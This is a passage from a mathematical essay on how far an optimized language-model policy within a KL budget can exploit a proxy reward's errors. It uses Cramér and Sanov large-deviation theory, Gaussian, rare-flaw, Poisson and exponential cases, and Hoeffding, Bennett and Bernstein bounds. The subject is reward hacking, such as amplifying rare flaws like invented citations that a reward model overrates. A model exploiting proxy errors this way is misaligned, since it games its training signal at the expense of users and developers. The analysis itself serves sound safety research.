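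For example, twelve draws might consist of four ordinary answers, one mildly overrated answer and seven badly overrated ones. These can appear in 3,960 orders, each with probability 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the total probability is 2.3 × 10⁻¹². The KL divergence of this composition from the reference policy is 2.03 nats, and exp(−12 × 2.03) is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The true probability is about a tenth of that, well within the permitted factor of 13³, or 2,197.

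The number of possible compositions is also at most (n + 1)^k, which grows only polynomially in n, while the probabilities shrink exponentially. So when many compositions satisfy a condition, the one with the smallest divergence sets the exponent, regardless of how many there are.

For errors with finitely many values, Cramér's theorem follows from Sanov's theorem. A sample's composition determines its mean error, so the event that the mean is at least μ + x corresponds to a set of compositions. By Sanov's theorem, the exponent is the smallest KL divergence from P among all distributions in that set, and for positive x the minimum falls where the mean is exactly μ + x. Finding this minimum is the same problem as finding the policy with the smallest KL divergence from P that raises average error by x. The solution is the tilted policy, and the minimum is Λ*(x).

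Information theorists, following Imre Csiszár, call the minimizing distribution the I-projection of P onto the set. The word "projection" is apt because distances add up as in Pythagoras's theorem. If Q has the same mean error as the tilted policy P_λ, the identity behind the change-of-measure inequality becomes

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖P_λ) + KL(P_λ‖P).

A policy could reach a mean error of 2.92 by using only ordinary and badly overrated answers. Its divergence from the reference policy would be 2.05 nats, which is the minimum of 1.95 plus its divergence of 0.10 from the tilted policy. Among samples with this mean, the fraction with no mildly overrated answers is therefore multiplied by about exp(−0.10) with each additional draw.

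Chernoff came close to this argument five years before Sanov. He showed that his bound was tight by using Stirling's formula to find the most probable composition that satisfied the constraint on the total. In that composition, each value's count is proportional to its original probability times an exponential of the value, so the proportions are the tilted probabilities.

### What a rare sample looks like

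Suppose a sample of n draws from the reference policy has a mean error of at least 2.92, which is unlikely. By the conditional limit theorem, the distribution of any single draw given this event converges to the tilted policy as n grows, and any fixed number of draws become independent of one another in the limit. Dembo and Zeitouni call this the Gibbs conditioning principle. In statistical mechanics, constraining the average energy of many particles likewise leads to an exponentially tilted distribution over energies.

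Sanov's theorem explains why. All compositions with a high enough mean are rare, but those that differ appreciably from the tilted policy are exponentially rarer than those near it. So when the mean is that high, the composition is almost certainly close to the tilted policy.

With only twelve draws, the conditional distribution roughly matches the tilted policy. Given a total of at least 35, a randomly chosen answer from the sample is ordinary with probability 0.38, mildly overrated with probability 0.04 and badly overrated with probability 0.58. Under the tilted policy, these probabilities are 0.34, 0.09 and 0.56. Seven badly overrated answers are enough to reach the total, so mildly overrated ones contribute little. At 120 draws, all three probabilities are within half a percentage point of those under the tilted policy.

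By the conditional limit theorem, the worst-case policy's answers resemble those the reference policy itself produces in rare large samples with unusually high average error. Someone who inspected a few answers from such a sample could hardly tell them from the output of an optimizer that had used its whole KL budget to increase error. This makes the worst-case policy less artificial than it can look, even though no developer sets out to reweight answers by the exponential of their errors.

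The theorem also connects filtering with tilting. A filter that accepts single answers with an error of at least 2.92 keeps only the badly overrated one, which overshoots the target and has a divergence of 4.61 nats. A filter that accepts or rejects whole batches by their average error comes much closer to the policy that meets the target with the least divergence. Its divergence per answer is 2.13 nats for batches of twelve and 1.98 for batches of 120. But it would have to discard about 130 billion batches of twelve for each one it accepted, so it is useful only as a thought experiment.

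### How far the analogy goes

The relation between KL divergence and average error does not require repeated sampling. Zajkowski (2015), in *A variational formula on the Cramér function of series of independent random variables*, states it for one random variable and credits it to Donsker and Varadhan. The formula has no sample size n and no limit, so the relation holds exactly even for a policy that writes a single answer.

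The formula exp(−nΛ*(x)) gives the probability of a rare average only to leading order in the exponent, and it can be far off for small n. With one draw, the probability of an error of at least 2.92 is 0.01, while the formula gives exp(−1.95), or 0.14.

The exponential decay also depends on the answers being independent. If all n answers were copies of a single draw, their average would reach 2.92 with probability 0.01 for every n. The frontier ε(K) for one answer would not change, because it depends only on how that answer's error is distributed. Anyone who applies Sanov's theorem to language models has to specify what the independent repetitions are.

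The formula exp(−nΛ*(x)) describes how rarely n random answers from the reference policy have an average error of x or more. It does not give the chance that training produces a bad policy, because an optimizer searches for high scores instead of sampling at random. An average error that has a one-in-130-billion chance of occurring in twelve answers from the reference policy is routine for a policy that has moved 1.95 nats toward higher error.

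Every exponential tail bound for averages of independent draws also bounds exploitable error. Suppose a theorem shows that, for every n, the probability that n draws average μ + x or more is at most a constant times exp(−n·r(x)). By Cramér's theorem the true exponent is Λ*(x), so r(x) is at most Λ*(x). Any policy that raises average error by x must have a divergence of at least Λ*(x), and therefore at least r(x).

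The obituary recommends Hoeffding's inequality as the easier variant of Chernoff's bound for coin flips. For errors confined to an interval of width w, its exponent is r(x) = 2x²/w². Setting 2x²/w² ≤ K and solving for x gives x ≤ w√(K/2), the same limit that Wahi derived from Pinsker's inequality. This limit is weak in the three-answer example because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every distribution on the interval, including one that puts half its probability at each end. For a rise of 2.78, its exponent is only 0.62 nats per draw, less than a third of the true 1.95.

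## Gaussian error and small budgets

For the three answers, finding ε(K) required solving for λ numerically. When the errors are Gaussian, the frontier has a one-line formula. The same formula describes the frontier for most other error distributions when the budget is small enough.

### The Gaussian case

Suppose that the error under the reference policy is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its density is proportional to exp(−(X − μ)²/(2σ²)), and tilting multiplies that density by an exponential in X. Completing the square in the exponent gives

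−(X − μ)²/(2σ²) + λ(X − μ) = −(X − μ − λσ²)²/(2σ²) + σ²λ²/2.

The first term on the right is a normal curve of the same width, with its centre moved up by λσ². The second is a constant, and it is the log of the average of exp(λ(X − μ)). So

Λ(λ) = σ²λ²/2.

The tilted policy raises the average error by Λ′(λ) = σ²λ, and its divergence is λΛ′(λ) − Λ(λ) = σ²λ²/2. Writing x for the rise and eliminating λ gives the rate function and its inverse:

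Λ*(x) = x²/(2σ²) and ε(K) = σ√(2K).

The worst policy therefore shifts the whole bell curve of errors upwards without changing its shape.

Doubling the exploitable error takes four times the KL budget. Raising the average error by one, two, three and four standard deviations takes 0.5, 2, 4.5 and 8 nats, so the successive steps take 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 nats. The reference density falls at the same pace, by a factor of e^0.5 between the mean and one standard deviation above it, e^1.5 over the next standard deviation and e^2.5 over the one after that. A policy centred on larger errors relies on outputs that are rarer under the reference, so it has to multiply their probabilities by larger factors.

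Filtering also falls short of the frontier when the error is Gaussian. Keeping only the one output in seven with the largest errors gives a KL divergence of 1.95 nats and raises the average error by 1.58σ, while the tilted policy with the same divergence raises it by 1.97σ.

### Why small budgets look Gaussian

A small budget allows only a small λ, so only the part of Λ near zero matters. There Λ starts at zero with slope zero, and its curvature is the variance of the error. If Λ is finite around zero, then Λ(λ) ≈ σ²λ²/2 for small λ whatever the distribution, and

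ε(K) ≈ σ√(2K) as K → 0.

Rey-Bellet gives a short proof. Putting λ = √(2K)/σ into the bound (K + Λ(λ))/λ shows that ε(K) is at most σ√(2K), up to a smaller remainder. The other direction requires showing that no large λ gives a much lower bound. Because Λ is convex, Λ(λ)/λ never decreases, so beyond any fixed λ the bound stays above a fixed positive number, while σ√(2K) shrinks to zero with K. The proof uses Λ only at positive λ, so the same law holds for a proxy that badly underrates some outputs, provided its error has finite variance.

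The Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound offers another way to see the result. Under this bound, a rise of x requires a chi-squared divergence of at least x²/σ². Close to the reference policy, KL is about half the chi-squared divergence, so the least KL for a rise of x is about x²/(2σ²). Papamichalis and colleagues use this approximation to extend their small-budget results from KL to a family of divergences, changing only the scale of the budget.

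Their network study also follows this law. They estimate a property of a network, such as how close it is to falling apart, and measure the loss by the squared error of the estimate. Within a small KL budget C, the worst expected loss exceeds the original expected loss ρ₀ by about 2ρ₀√C. This matches σ√(2K) with K = C. Their uncertainty about the property is approximately normal, so the squared error, which averages ρ₀, has a standard deviation σ of about √2·ρ₀. A budget of 0.01 nats therefore allows the expected loss to rise by up to about 20%.

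### What skew adds

The next term depends on the third cumulant, κ₃ = E_P[(X − μ)³]. It is positive when large errors above the mean outweigh those below it, as they do for a proxy that is usually about right and occasionally far too generous. With this term included,

Λ(λ) ≈ σ²λ²/2 + κ₃λ³/6.

The bound (K + Λ(λ))/λ then gains an extra κ₃λ²/6. The best λ also moves slightly, but the bound is flat near its minimum, so this movement has no effect at the order that matters here. Substituting the Gaussian value λ² = 2K/σ² gives

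ε(K) ≈ σ√(2K) + κ₃K/(3σ²).

*Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (Lam, 2013) derived this expansion for simulations whose inputs may be slightly wrong, such as a queue with misjudged arrival times. Lam solves for λ as a series in √K and shows that the remainder is of order K^(3/2).

Positive skew makes the proxy more exploitable because tilting changes the variance of the error. Under the tilted policy, the variance is Λ″(λ), or about σ² + κ₃λ. A Gaussian error has the same variance at any λ. Positive skew makes the variance grow with λ, so each further increase in λ raises the average error by more. Exploitation slows down under negative skew because the variance shrinks.

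With K = 0.01 and σ = 1, the average of a Gaussian error can rise by 0.141. An exponentially distributed error with the same variance has κ₃ = 2, so the formula gives a rise of 0.141 + 0.007 = 0.148, which matches the exact value to three decimal places. Lam notes that when minimizing the average, the square-root term changes sign but the skew term does not. The same budget can therefore lower the average exponential error by only 0.135.

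The three answers are far more skewed, with σ = 0.566 and κ₃ = 1.20:

| KL budget (nats) | σ√(2K) | With the skew term | Exact ε(K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.080 | 0.093 | 0.092 |
| 0.1 | 0.253 | 0.378 | 0.365 |
| 1.95 | 1.12 | 3.56 | 2.78 |

At 0.01 nats the Gaussian term alone is 13% too low, and adding the skew term removes nearly all of the discrepancy. At 1.95 nats the approximation is unusable with or without the skew term. The two terms are equal at K = 18σ⁶/κ₃², which serves as a rough warning sign. This budget is 0.41 nats for the three answers and 4.5 nats for the exponential error.

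Even the leading term can be hard to estimate from data when the error is skewed. A sample of 50 answers from the reference policy has a 60% chance of containing no badly overrated answer. The standard deviation in a sample without one would typically be about 0.29, half the true value, and the estimate of exploitable error would be too low by the same factor.

### Sub-Gaussian error

Many theoretical papers obtain a square-root law at every budget by assuming that the error, or the reward, is sub-Gaussian. This means that for some constant s,

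Λ(λ) ≤ s²λ²/2 for every λ.

The assumption replaces the true Λ with a quadratic ceiling. Since ε(K) is the infimum of (K + Λ(λ))/λ, a larger Λ can only increase it, and the Gaussian calculation then gives

ε(K) ≤ s√(2K).

Mroueh proves this bound for rewards. Bounded rewards are always sub-Gaussian, but Mroueh considers boundedness unrealistic because most reward models end in a linear layer that can output any number. Mroueh also points out that no training algorithm can exceed the bound, and that the way to raise it is to start from a reference model whose rewards have a fatter tail. For proxy error, a fatter tail is a risk because it raises the bound on exploitation.

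The quadratic ceiling is also necessary if s√(2K) is to limit the change in the average in both directions. A textbook by Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart contains this result, and Agrawal and Horel later recovered it as a special case of their corollary on lower bounds for KL. A theorem of Bobkov and Götze, presented in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012), applies to every error function that changes by at most one unit per unit of distance between outputs. A single constant s works for all of these functions if and only if KL limits how far, on average, a policy can move outputs from where the reference policy puts them. A developer who knew only that the proxy's error varied this smoothly could use such a constant.

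How loose the bound is depends on the gap between s and σ. In *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables*, Arbel, Marchal and Nguyen (2019) show that the smallest valid s² is the largest value of 2Λ(λ)/λ² over all λ. (Statisticians call this smallest s² the proxy variance, a term unrelated to reward proxies.) This ratio tends to σ² as λ approaches zero, so s is at least σ. They can be equal only if κ₃ = 0 and the fourth cumulant, E_P[(X − μ)⁴] − 3σ⁴, is at most zero.

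For the three answers, the smallest s is 1.60, nearly three times the standard deviation. At 0.01 nats the bound allows a rise of 0.227, about two and a half times the true rise of 0.092. At 1.95 nats it allows 3.17, while the true rise is 2.78. The bound is exact only at about 4.48 nats, close to the end of the frontier. Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of the same form, with s equal to half the width of the interval of errors, or 2.5 in this example.

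Symmetry does not guarantee a tight bound. *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for 3-mass distributions* (2025) shows that if an error equals −a or a with probability p each and is otherwise zero, s exceeds σ whenever p is below 1/6. At p = 0.01, s² is about 5.4 times the variance, because the rare large errors contribute little to the variance but dominate Λ once λ is large. Cutting off the tails does not guarantee a tight bound either. Barreto, Marchal and Arbel (2024) found in *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for truncated Gaussian and exponential random variables* that a truncated Gaussian has s = σ only if the truncation is symmetric about the mean, and that a truncated exponential never does.

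Monteiro Paes and colleagues object that Mroueh's result is only an upper bound, that it depends on the optimally aligned model, which developers do not have, and that it assumes sub-Gaussian rewards. They present their exact formula, in which the gain is the sum of the two KL divergences divided by λ, as disproving the square-root scaling. But the formula gives that same scaling for a Gaussian reward, because the two divergences are then equal and the gain is 2K/λ = σ√(2K). Mroueh also avoids the dependence on the aligned model by replacing that model's divergence with the budget. Their objection does hold against treating s√(2K) as the gain an optimizer will achieve on a skewed reward.

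### Thin tails at large budgets

As the budget grows, the variance and skew matter less and the upper tail of the error matters more. Suppose that the chance of an error above t falls like exp(−t^β), with β greater than 1. Then, for large K,

ε(K) grows like K^(1/β).

Filtering is enough to prove half of the argument, the lower bound on mean error. Keeping only outputs with errors above t uses about t^β nats of KL divergence, and their mean error is at least t. A budget of K nats therefore allows a mean error of at least about K^(1/β).

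The other half has to show that no policy does much better. In the average of exp(λX), an error of size t contributes roughly exp(λt − t^β), since its weight is exp(λt) and its probability is about exp(−t^β). For large λ the biggest contribution dominates, so

Λ(λ) ≈ sup over t of {λt − t^β}.

The right-hand side is the Legendre transform of t^β. Because t^β is convex, a second transform recovers t^β, so Λ*(x) grows like x^β and its inverse grows like K^(1/β). Subtracting μ from the error changes Λ by only λμ, which is negligible because Λ grows faster than any multiple of λ.

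Kasahara's 1978 Tauberian theorem makes the approximation for Λ rigorous. Tauberian theorems recover the behaviour of a function from that of an average of it. *On perpetuities with light tails* (Kołodziejek, 2017) states Kasahara's result using Legendre transforms. For a non-negative variable with finite exponential averages, minus the log of the tail probability behaves like a function k if and only if the log of the exponential average behaves like the Legendre transform of k. The function k can be any power above 1, optionally multiplied by a slowly changing factor such as a logarithm. Negative errors don't affect this result, because replacing them with zero changes the average of exp(λX) by at most 1.

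Cadena (2015), in *A note on Tauberian Theorems of Exponential Type*, gives explicit constants for tails of the form exp(−Bt^β), which lead to ε(K) ≈ (K/B)^(1/β). For a Gaussian error, β is 2 and B is 1/(2σ²), so the formula gives σ√(2K). With B = 1, raising the budget from 1 to 16 nats multiplies the predicted error by 6.3 when β is 1.5, by 4 when β is 2, and by 2 when β is 4. When β is between 1 and 2, the error grows faster than √K for large K, so no sub-Gaussian bound can hold even though ε(K) is finite at every budget. At β = 1, Λ is infinite for large λ, and below 1 it is infinite at every positive λ.

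The rule describes long-run growth and can be misleading at moderate budgets. For a non-negative error whose chance of exceeding t is exactly exp(−t⁴), the rule gives a mean error of 2 at 16 nats, close to the worst policy's actual mean of about 2.07. But the mean under the reference policy is already 0.91, so optimization adds only about 1.17.

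## Rare flaws and counts of flaws

Many proxy errors are all-or-nothing, unlike a Gaussian error, which varies continuously. For example, an answer either contains an invented citation or it doesn't. Suppose a flaw like this adds one undeserved point to the reward model's score, and a fraction p of the reference policy's outputs have it. The proxy error X is then 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the average error under any policy is the fraction of its outputs with the flaw.

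### The divergence between two coins

With only two possible errors, the cumulant generating function is

Λ(λ) = log(1 − p + p·exp(λ)) − λp.

Tilting multiplies the odds of the flaw by exp(λ) and changes nothing else, so the flawed outputs keep their relative probabilities, and so do the sound ones. If q is the flaw's frequency under the tilted policy, then q/(1 − q) = exp(λ)·p/(1 − p). Solving for λ and substituting it into the tilted policy's divergence, λΛ′(λ) − Λ(λ), gives the rate function:

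Λ*(q − p) = kl(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability q and one that does so with probability p. *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications* (2018) gives it as the exponent in Chernoff's bound for coin flips.

If a flaw appears in one output in a thousand and the budget is 1 nat, solving kl(q‖0.001) = 1 numerically gives q ≈ 0.221. The budget can therefore raise the flaw's frequency by 0.220, which multiplies its odds by about 283.

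As q approaches 1, the divergence approaches log(1/p), which is 6.9 nats for this flaw. At that budget every output can have the flaw, so a larger budget can't increase the error further. The frontier for the three answers ended at log 100 for the same reason. Gourgoulias and colleagues prove that a frontier can level off at a finite budget only if the error has an upper limit. Even then, it doesn't level off if the errors spread continuously up to the limit, because no single output there has positive probability and policies can approach the limit but never reach it.

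The same calculation applies to any event with a known probability. Gourgoulias and colleagues fitted a lifetime distribution to tests of twelve lithium batteries and bounded the error in the predicted chance of early failure. Under their model, about 5.3% of batteries fail within 500 cycles. If the true distribution is within 0.01 nats of the model, the true share could be as high as 8.7%, and within 0.1 nats it could be as high as 17.8%.

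### Rarity protects only logarithmically

With a KL budget of 1 nat, an optimizer can raise the frequency of a flaw from one output in a million to 0.095. Someone who read 1,000 answers from the reference policy would have a 99.9% chance of never seeing this flaw. For a flaw that starts at one output in a thousand, the worst frequency is 0.221, so making the flaw a thousand times rarer reduces the worst frequency only by a factor of 2.3.

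Rearranging the rate function shows why:

kl(q‖p) = q log(1/p) + (1 − q) log(1/(1 − p)) − h(q),

where h(q) is the entropy of a coin with bias q. The middle term is negligible for small p, and the entropy is never more than log 2. Below saturation, the worst frequency therefore lies between K/log(1/p) and (K + log 2)/log(1/p), and p enters both limits only through its logarithm. For the one-in-a-million flaw and 1 nat, the limits are 0.072 and 0.123.

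Making an output certain to have the flaw takes log(1/p) nats, and a policy can do this for some outputs while leaving the rest almost unchanged. Halving the frequency of the one-in-a-thousand flaw in the reference policy would lower the highest frequency possible within a budget of 1 nat only from 0.221 to 0.197.

Because the dependence is so weak, developers need only a rough estimate of p. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses the divergence between coins to infer an unknown frequency from a sample. If p̂ is the observed frequency in n draws, the average of exp(n·kl(p̂‖p)) is at most n + 1. By Markov's inequality, kl(p̂‖p) is at most log(20(n + 1))/n with probability at least 95%.

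Suppose developers check 10,000 reference outputs and find no flaw. The textbook's bound puts p below 0.0012, while Hoeffding's inequality puts it only below 0.012. Because the sample contains no flaws, one can also solve (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives a bound of 0.0003. With a KL budget of 1 nat, the corresponding limits on the flaw's frequency after optimization are 0.229, 0.376 and 0.182. The bounds on p differ by a factor of up to about 40, but the limits after optimization differ by a factor of only about two.

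All of this assumes that the flaw is worth one point however rare it is. If a flaw's worth can grow without limit as it gets rarer, even logarithmic protection can fail.

### Why the simple formulas miss

For the one-in-a-thousand flaw and a budget of 1 nat, the true rise is 0.220. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of √(K/2), or about 0.71, which is more than three times the true rise. The variance formula σ√(2K) gives about 0.045, roughly a fifth of the true rise.

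Both formulas replace Λ with a parabola, and so assume that the variance of the error stays the same as λ grows. The variance under the tilted policy is q(1 − q), which rises from 0.001 to 0.172 at the worst policy for 1 nat. The variance formula uses the starting value throughout, so its result is too low. Hoeffding's inequality uses 1/4 throughout, which is the variance when half of all outputs have the flaw, so its result is too high. *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (Hoeffding, 1994, a reprint of a 1963 paper) derives bounds that depend only on the endpoints of each variable's range.

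The variance formula gives a valid upper bound on the change when a flaw becomes rarer. *Phase Transitions in Bandits with Switching Constraints* (2019) proves that lowering a flaw's frequency from p to q, with p at most 1/2, takes a divergence of at least (p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)). A budget of K can therefore lower the frequency by at most σ√(2K). This bound holds because the variance shrinks as the flaw becomes rarer.

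One can also look for the best parabola for a given p. Michael Kearns and Lawrence Saul found it in 1998:

Λ(λ) ≤ λ²(1 − 2p) / (4 log((1 − p)/p)).

*On the Concentration of the Missing Mass* (2012) proves the inequality rigorously and points out that, for every p, it is an equality at some λ. It limits the rise in the flaw's frequency to

√(K(1 − 2p) / log((1 − p)/p)),

which is 0.38 in the example. Erik Ordentlich and Marcelo Weinberger obtained the same limit in 2005 as a refinement of Pinsker's inequality, and *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) describes the two results as dual to each other. The refinement helps most when the flaw is rare, as *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* notes.

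The bound of 0.38 is well above 0.220 because the best parabola touches Λ at a much stronger tilt than 1 nat allows. The two curves touch at λ = 2 log((1 − p)/p), about 13.8 here, where 99.9% of outputs have the flaw, while the best λ for 1 nat is 5.6. *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds* (2026) finds the best parabola when λ has an upper limit. With a limit of 5.65, the coefficient of λ² falls from 0.036 to 0.0076.

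### Counting many small flaws

A long answer can contain several flaws, each worth a point. If flaws could occur in many places, independently and with a small probability in each, the total number is approximately Poisson. If its mean is 1, the reference policy produces k flaws with probability exp(−1)/k!, so 37% of answers have none and fewer than 2% have more than three.

The average of exp(λX) for this count is exp(exp(λ) − 1), so

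Λ(λ) = exp(λ) − 1 − λ.

Tilting multiplies the probability of k flaws by exp(λk), which produces another Poisson distribution, with mean y = exp(λ). The flaws remain independent of one another and each becomes more common. The tilted policy's divergence, λΛ′(λ) − Λ(λ), is then

Λ*(y − 1) = y log y − y + 1.

The coin formula gives the same result. If a flaw can occur in each of n places with probability 1/n, raising the expected number of flaws to y takes n·kl(y/n‖1/n) nats, which tends to y log y − y + 1 as n grows.

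A budget of 10 nats raises the expected count from 1 to 8.17, an excess of 7.17. A Gaussian error with the same variance could rise by only √20, or 4.47. (With 100 places instead of an unlimited number, the count would reach 8.05.) The count rises further than the Gaussian error because each additional flaw takes fewer nats. At a mean of y, raising the count by one takes roughly log y nats, or about 2.1 nats near the end of this budget. For the Gaussian error, the number of nats per point equals the rise so far, which reaches 4.47 at the end of the budget.

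Mishura, Ralchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions*, solved the Poisson case in closed form. Entropic value-at-risk is a measure of financial risk that equals μ + ε(K), with K set to minus the log of a chosen risk level. For a count with mean 1, their result gives

y = (K − 1) / W((K − 1)/e),

where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of w·exp(w). (At K = 1 the formula becomes 0/0, and y is e.) For large K the term y log y dominates the rate function, so y grows like K/log K. The approach to that growth rate is slow:

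| KL budget (nats) | Exact excess | K/log K | Gaussian, √(2K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.17 | 4.34 | 4.47 |
| 100 | 36.7 | 21.7 | 14.1 |
| 1,000 | 225 | 145 | 44.7 |

Removing flaws at random gives limited protection here too. Mishura and colleagues show that if each flaw counts only with some fixed probability, the total is still Poisson, with a smaller mean. Suppose a filter catches half of all flaws and remains as accurate after optimization. The expected number of missed flaws is 0.5 under the reference policy, but a KL budget of 10 nats can still raise it to 6.24, compared with 8.17 without the filter.

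Flaws can also vary in size. Suppose an answer has one flaw on average, and each flaw changes the proxy score by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and variance 1. Flaws then lower the score as often as they raise it, so the average error starts at zero. A KL budget of 10 nats can still raise it by 7.78, more than when every flaw was worth exactly one point. The worst policy within that budget produces about 4.5 flaws per answer, with an average size of 1.73. Because a policy can increase both the number of flaws and their size, the largest possible rise grows like K/√(2 log K), which is faster than K/log K.

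### Hoeffding, Bennett and Bernstein

George Bennett's 1962 inequality improves on Hoeffding's by using the variance v of the error as well as b, the most by which the error can exceed its mean. Gourgoulias and colleagues turn both inequalities into bounds on how much an average can change within a KL budget. The sharpest form of Bennett's inequality replaces the real error with one that takes only two values. As Rey-Bellet sets out, the higher value is the real error's upper limit and has probability v/(v + b²). This two-valued error is the most exploitable of all errors with the same mean, variance and upper limit, so the rate function for a rare flaw gives a bound for every bounded error.

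Each extra fact tightens the limit. At 1.95 nats, Hoeffding's inequality limits the mean error to 5.08. Another bound from Gourgoulias and colleagues, which needs the range and the mean but not the variance, lowers the limit to 3.56. Adding the variance lowers it to 3.06. The exact value is 2.92.

The more familiar form of Bennett's inequality is slightly weaker. Its derivation in *Chernoff Cramer*, a set of notes from the University of Washington, replaces log(1 + u) with u, and the result has the same form as the bound for a Poisson count:

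Λ*(x) ≥ (v/b²)·[(1 + z) log(1 + z) − z], where z = bx/v.

With v = b = 1 and y = 1 + z, the right-hand side equals y log y − y + 1. This form models every error as a rescaled Poisson count, so it works well for rare flaws but never saturates.

Bernstein's inequality replaces the Poisson expression with a simpler one. For a KL budget, Rey-Bellet gives it as

ε(K) ≤ √(2vK) + bK/3.

The first term is the variance formula. For the Poisson count, the second term, bK/3, equals the skew correction for small budgets, so by Bernstein's inequality the two-term approximation is an upper bound on the excess at every budget. At 10 nats the bound is 7.81, close to the true excess of 7.17. At 1,000 nats it is 378, well above the true 225, because the second term grows in proportion to K.

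For the one-in-a-thousand flaw, the different methods give these values for the largest rise in frequency:

| Method | 0.01 nats | 1 nat | 5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance formula (not a bound) | 0.0045 | 0.045 | 0.100 |
| Exact rate function | 0.0072 | 0.220 | 0.796 |
| Bennett, Poisson form | 0.0072 | 0.225 | 0.865 |
| Bernstein | 0.0078 | 0.378 | 0.999 |
| Kearns–Saul | 0.038 | 0.380 | 0.850 |
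| Hoeffding | 0.071 | 0.707 | 0.999 |

At 5 nats, the Bernstein and Hoeffding formulas give values above 1, so the table caps them at 0.999, the rise at which every output has the flaw. Bennett's bound is nearly exact at small budgets, but by 5 nats the Kearns–Saul bound is tighter.

*A refinement of Bennett's inequality with applications to portfolio optimization* (2018) found in numerical comparisons that Hoeffding's inequality does poorly unless the variance is large. A flaw that affects half of all outputs has the largest variance possible on this range. For such a flaw and a budget of 0.1 nats, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the rise at 0.224, and the true maximum is 0.220.

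## Error with an exponential tail

For Gaussian errors and Poisson counts, each further unit of average error takes more nats than the one before. When the error has an exponential tail, the number of nats needed for each further unit levels off.

### The exponential error

Suppose that the error under the reference policy is exponential with mean 1, so that it exceeds t with probability exp(−t). The average of exp(λX) is 1/(1 − λ) when λ is below 1 and infinite otherwise. So

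Λ(λ) = −log(1 − λ) − λ for 0 < λ < 1.

Multiplying the density exp(−x) by exp(λx) and rescaling gives another exponential distribution, with the larger mean y = 1/(1 − λ). Substituting λ = 1 − 1/y into the tilted policy's divergence, λΛ′(λ) − Λ(λ), gives the rate function:

Λ*(y − 1) = y − 1 − log y.

Here y is the total mean error and y − 1 is the rise. Setting the divergence equal to K and rearranging gives

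ε(K) = K + log(1 + ε(K)).

The exploitable error is therefore the budget plus a logarithm. With 10 nats, y is 13.6 and the average error can rise by 12.6. The three distributions below all have variance 1:

| KL budget (nats) | Gaussian | Poisson count | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.72 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 4.47 | 7.17 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 36.7 | 104.7 |

The slope of ε(K) is 1/λ, which here equals 1 + 1/ε(K). At 10 nats, the slope is 1.08 units of error per nat. It falls towards 1 as K grows but never reaches it, so each additional nat adds more than one unit of error.

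Filtering shows where the constant rate comes from. Keeping only outputs with errors above t takes exactly t nats. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so the excess over t is also exponential with mean 1. The mean error of the filtered outputs is therefore t + 1, which increases by one unit per nat. At 10 nats, the best policy's mean error is only 2.6 higher than this filter's.

### The ceiling on λ

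Write λ_max for the ceiling on λ, the value above which Λ is infinite. It is 1 for the exponential error with mean 1, and 1/m if the mean is m. For any error with a finite, positive ceiling,

ε(K)/K → 1/λ_max as K → ∞.

Since Λ is never negative, every bound (K + Λ(λ))/λ is at least K/λ_max, and so is their infimum. Conversely, for any fixed λ just below λ_max, the bound is K/λ plus a constant that becomes negligible relative to K as K grows. So in the limit of large K, raising the average error by one unit takes λ_max nats.

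An exponential tail is the boundary case because it is the only one in which the ceiling on λ is both positive and finite. With a thinner tail, as in the cases that follow the K^(1/β) rule, λ can increase without limit and each further unit of error takes more nats than the last. With a heavier tail, Λ is infinite at every positive λ. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) put the boundary at the same place for language-model rewards in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They bound the chance of a reward larger than t by a multiple of exp(−(t/s)^θ), where s sets the scale, and call the reward genuinely heavy-tailed when θ is below 1.

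Agrawal and Horel prove that Λ is finite on an interval around zero if and only if every policy with finite KL divergence has a finite average error. An error with exponential tails on both sides barely meets this condition, so no finite KL budget can make its average infinite, even if the policy concentrates on extremely large errors.

The inequality ε(K) ≥ K/λ_max holds at every budget, regardless of how common the errors are. If 99.9% of outputs have no error and the rest have an exponential error with mean 1, λ_max is still 1. A budget of 10 nats can then raise the average error by 10.2, compared with 12.6 when every output has such an error. Under the worst policy, about 10% of outputs have an error, with an average size of 106. A check of 1,000 reference outputs would have a 37% chance of finding no errors. Rarity gives even less protection here than for a one-point flaw, because the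 optimizer can compensate by selecting larger errors.

Adding errors does not change the ceiling either. The sum of ten independent exponential errors has a gamma distribution, which is Agrawal and Horel's example of a function whose Λ is finite near zero but not everywhere. With 10 nats, the sum can rise by 21.5, compared with 12.6 for a single error. With 1,000 nats, the sum can rise by 1,047 and a single error by 1,007.

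The ceiling also matters when training penalizes KL divergence instead of capping it. If the penalty coefficient is below 1/λ_max, each further nat adds more error than the penalty subtracts, so the penalized error has no maximum. For the exponential error with mean 1, the policy can drift without limit at any coefficient below 1. A hard cap of 10 nats still limits the rise in error to 12.6.

### The sub-gamma bound

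Few error distributions have a rate function as simple as the exponential one. The sub-gamma condition gives a usable formula for many of the others. Mroueh defines it, for a variance factor v and a scale c > 0, as

Λ(λ) ≤ vλ² / (2(1 − cλ)) for 0 < λ < 1/c.

The condition covers only λ between 0 and 1/c, but a lemma in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) shows that this is enough to limit how far the average can move in one direction.

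The algebra is short. Substituting the condition into (K + Λ(λ))/λ and writing s for 1/λ − c gives

cK + Ks + v/(2s).

Any positive s is allowed, because every such s corresponds to a λ between 0 and 1/c. The last two terms are smallest at s = √(v/(2K)), where they add up to √(2vK). Therefore

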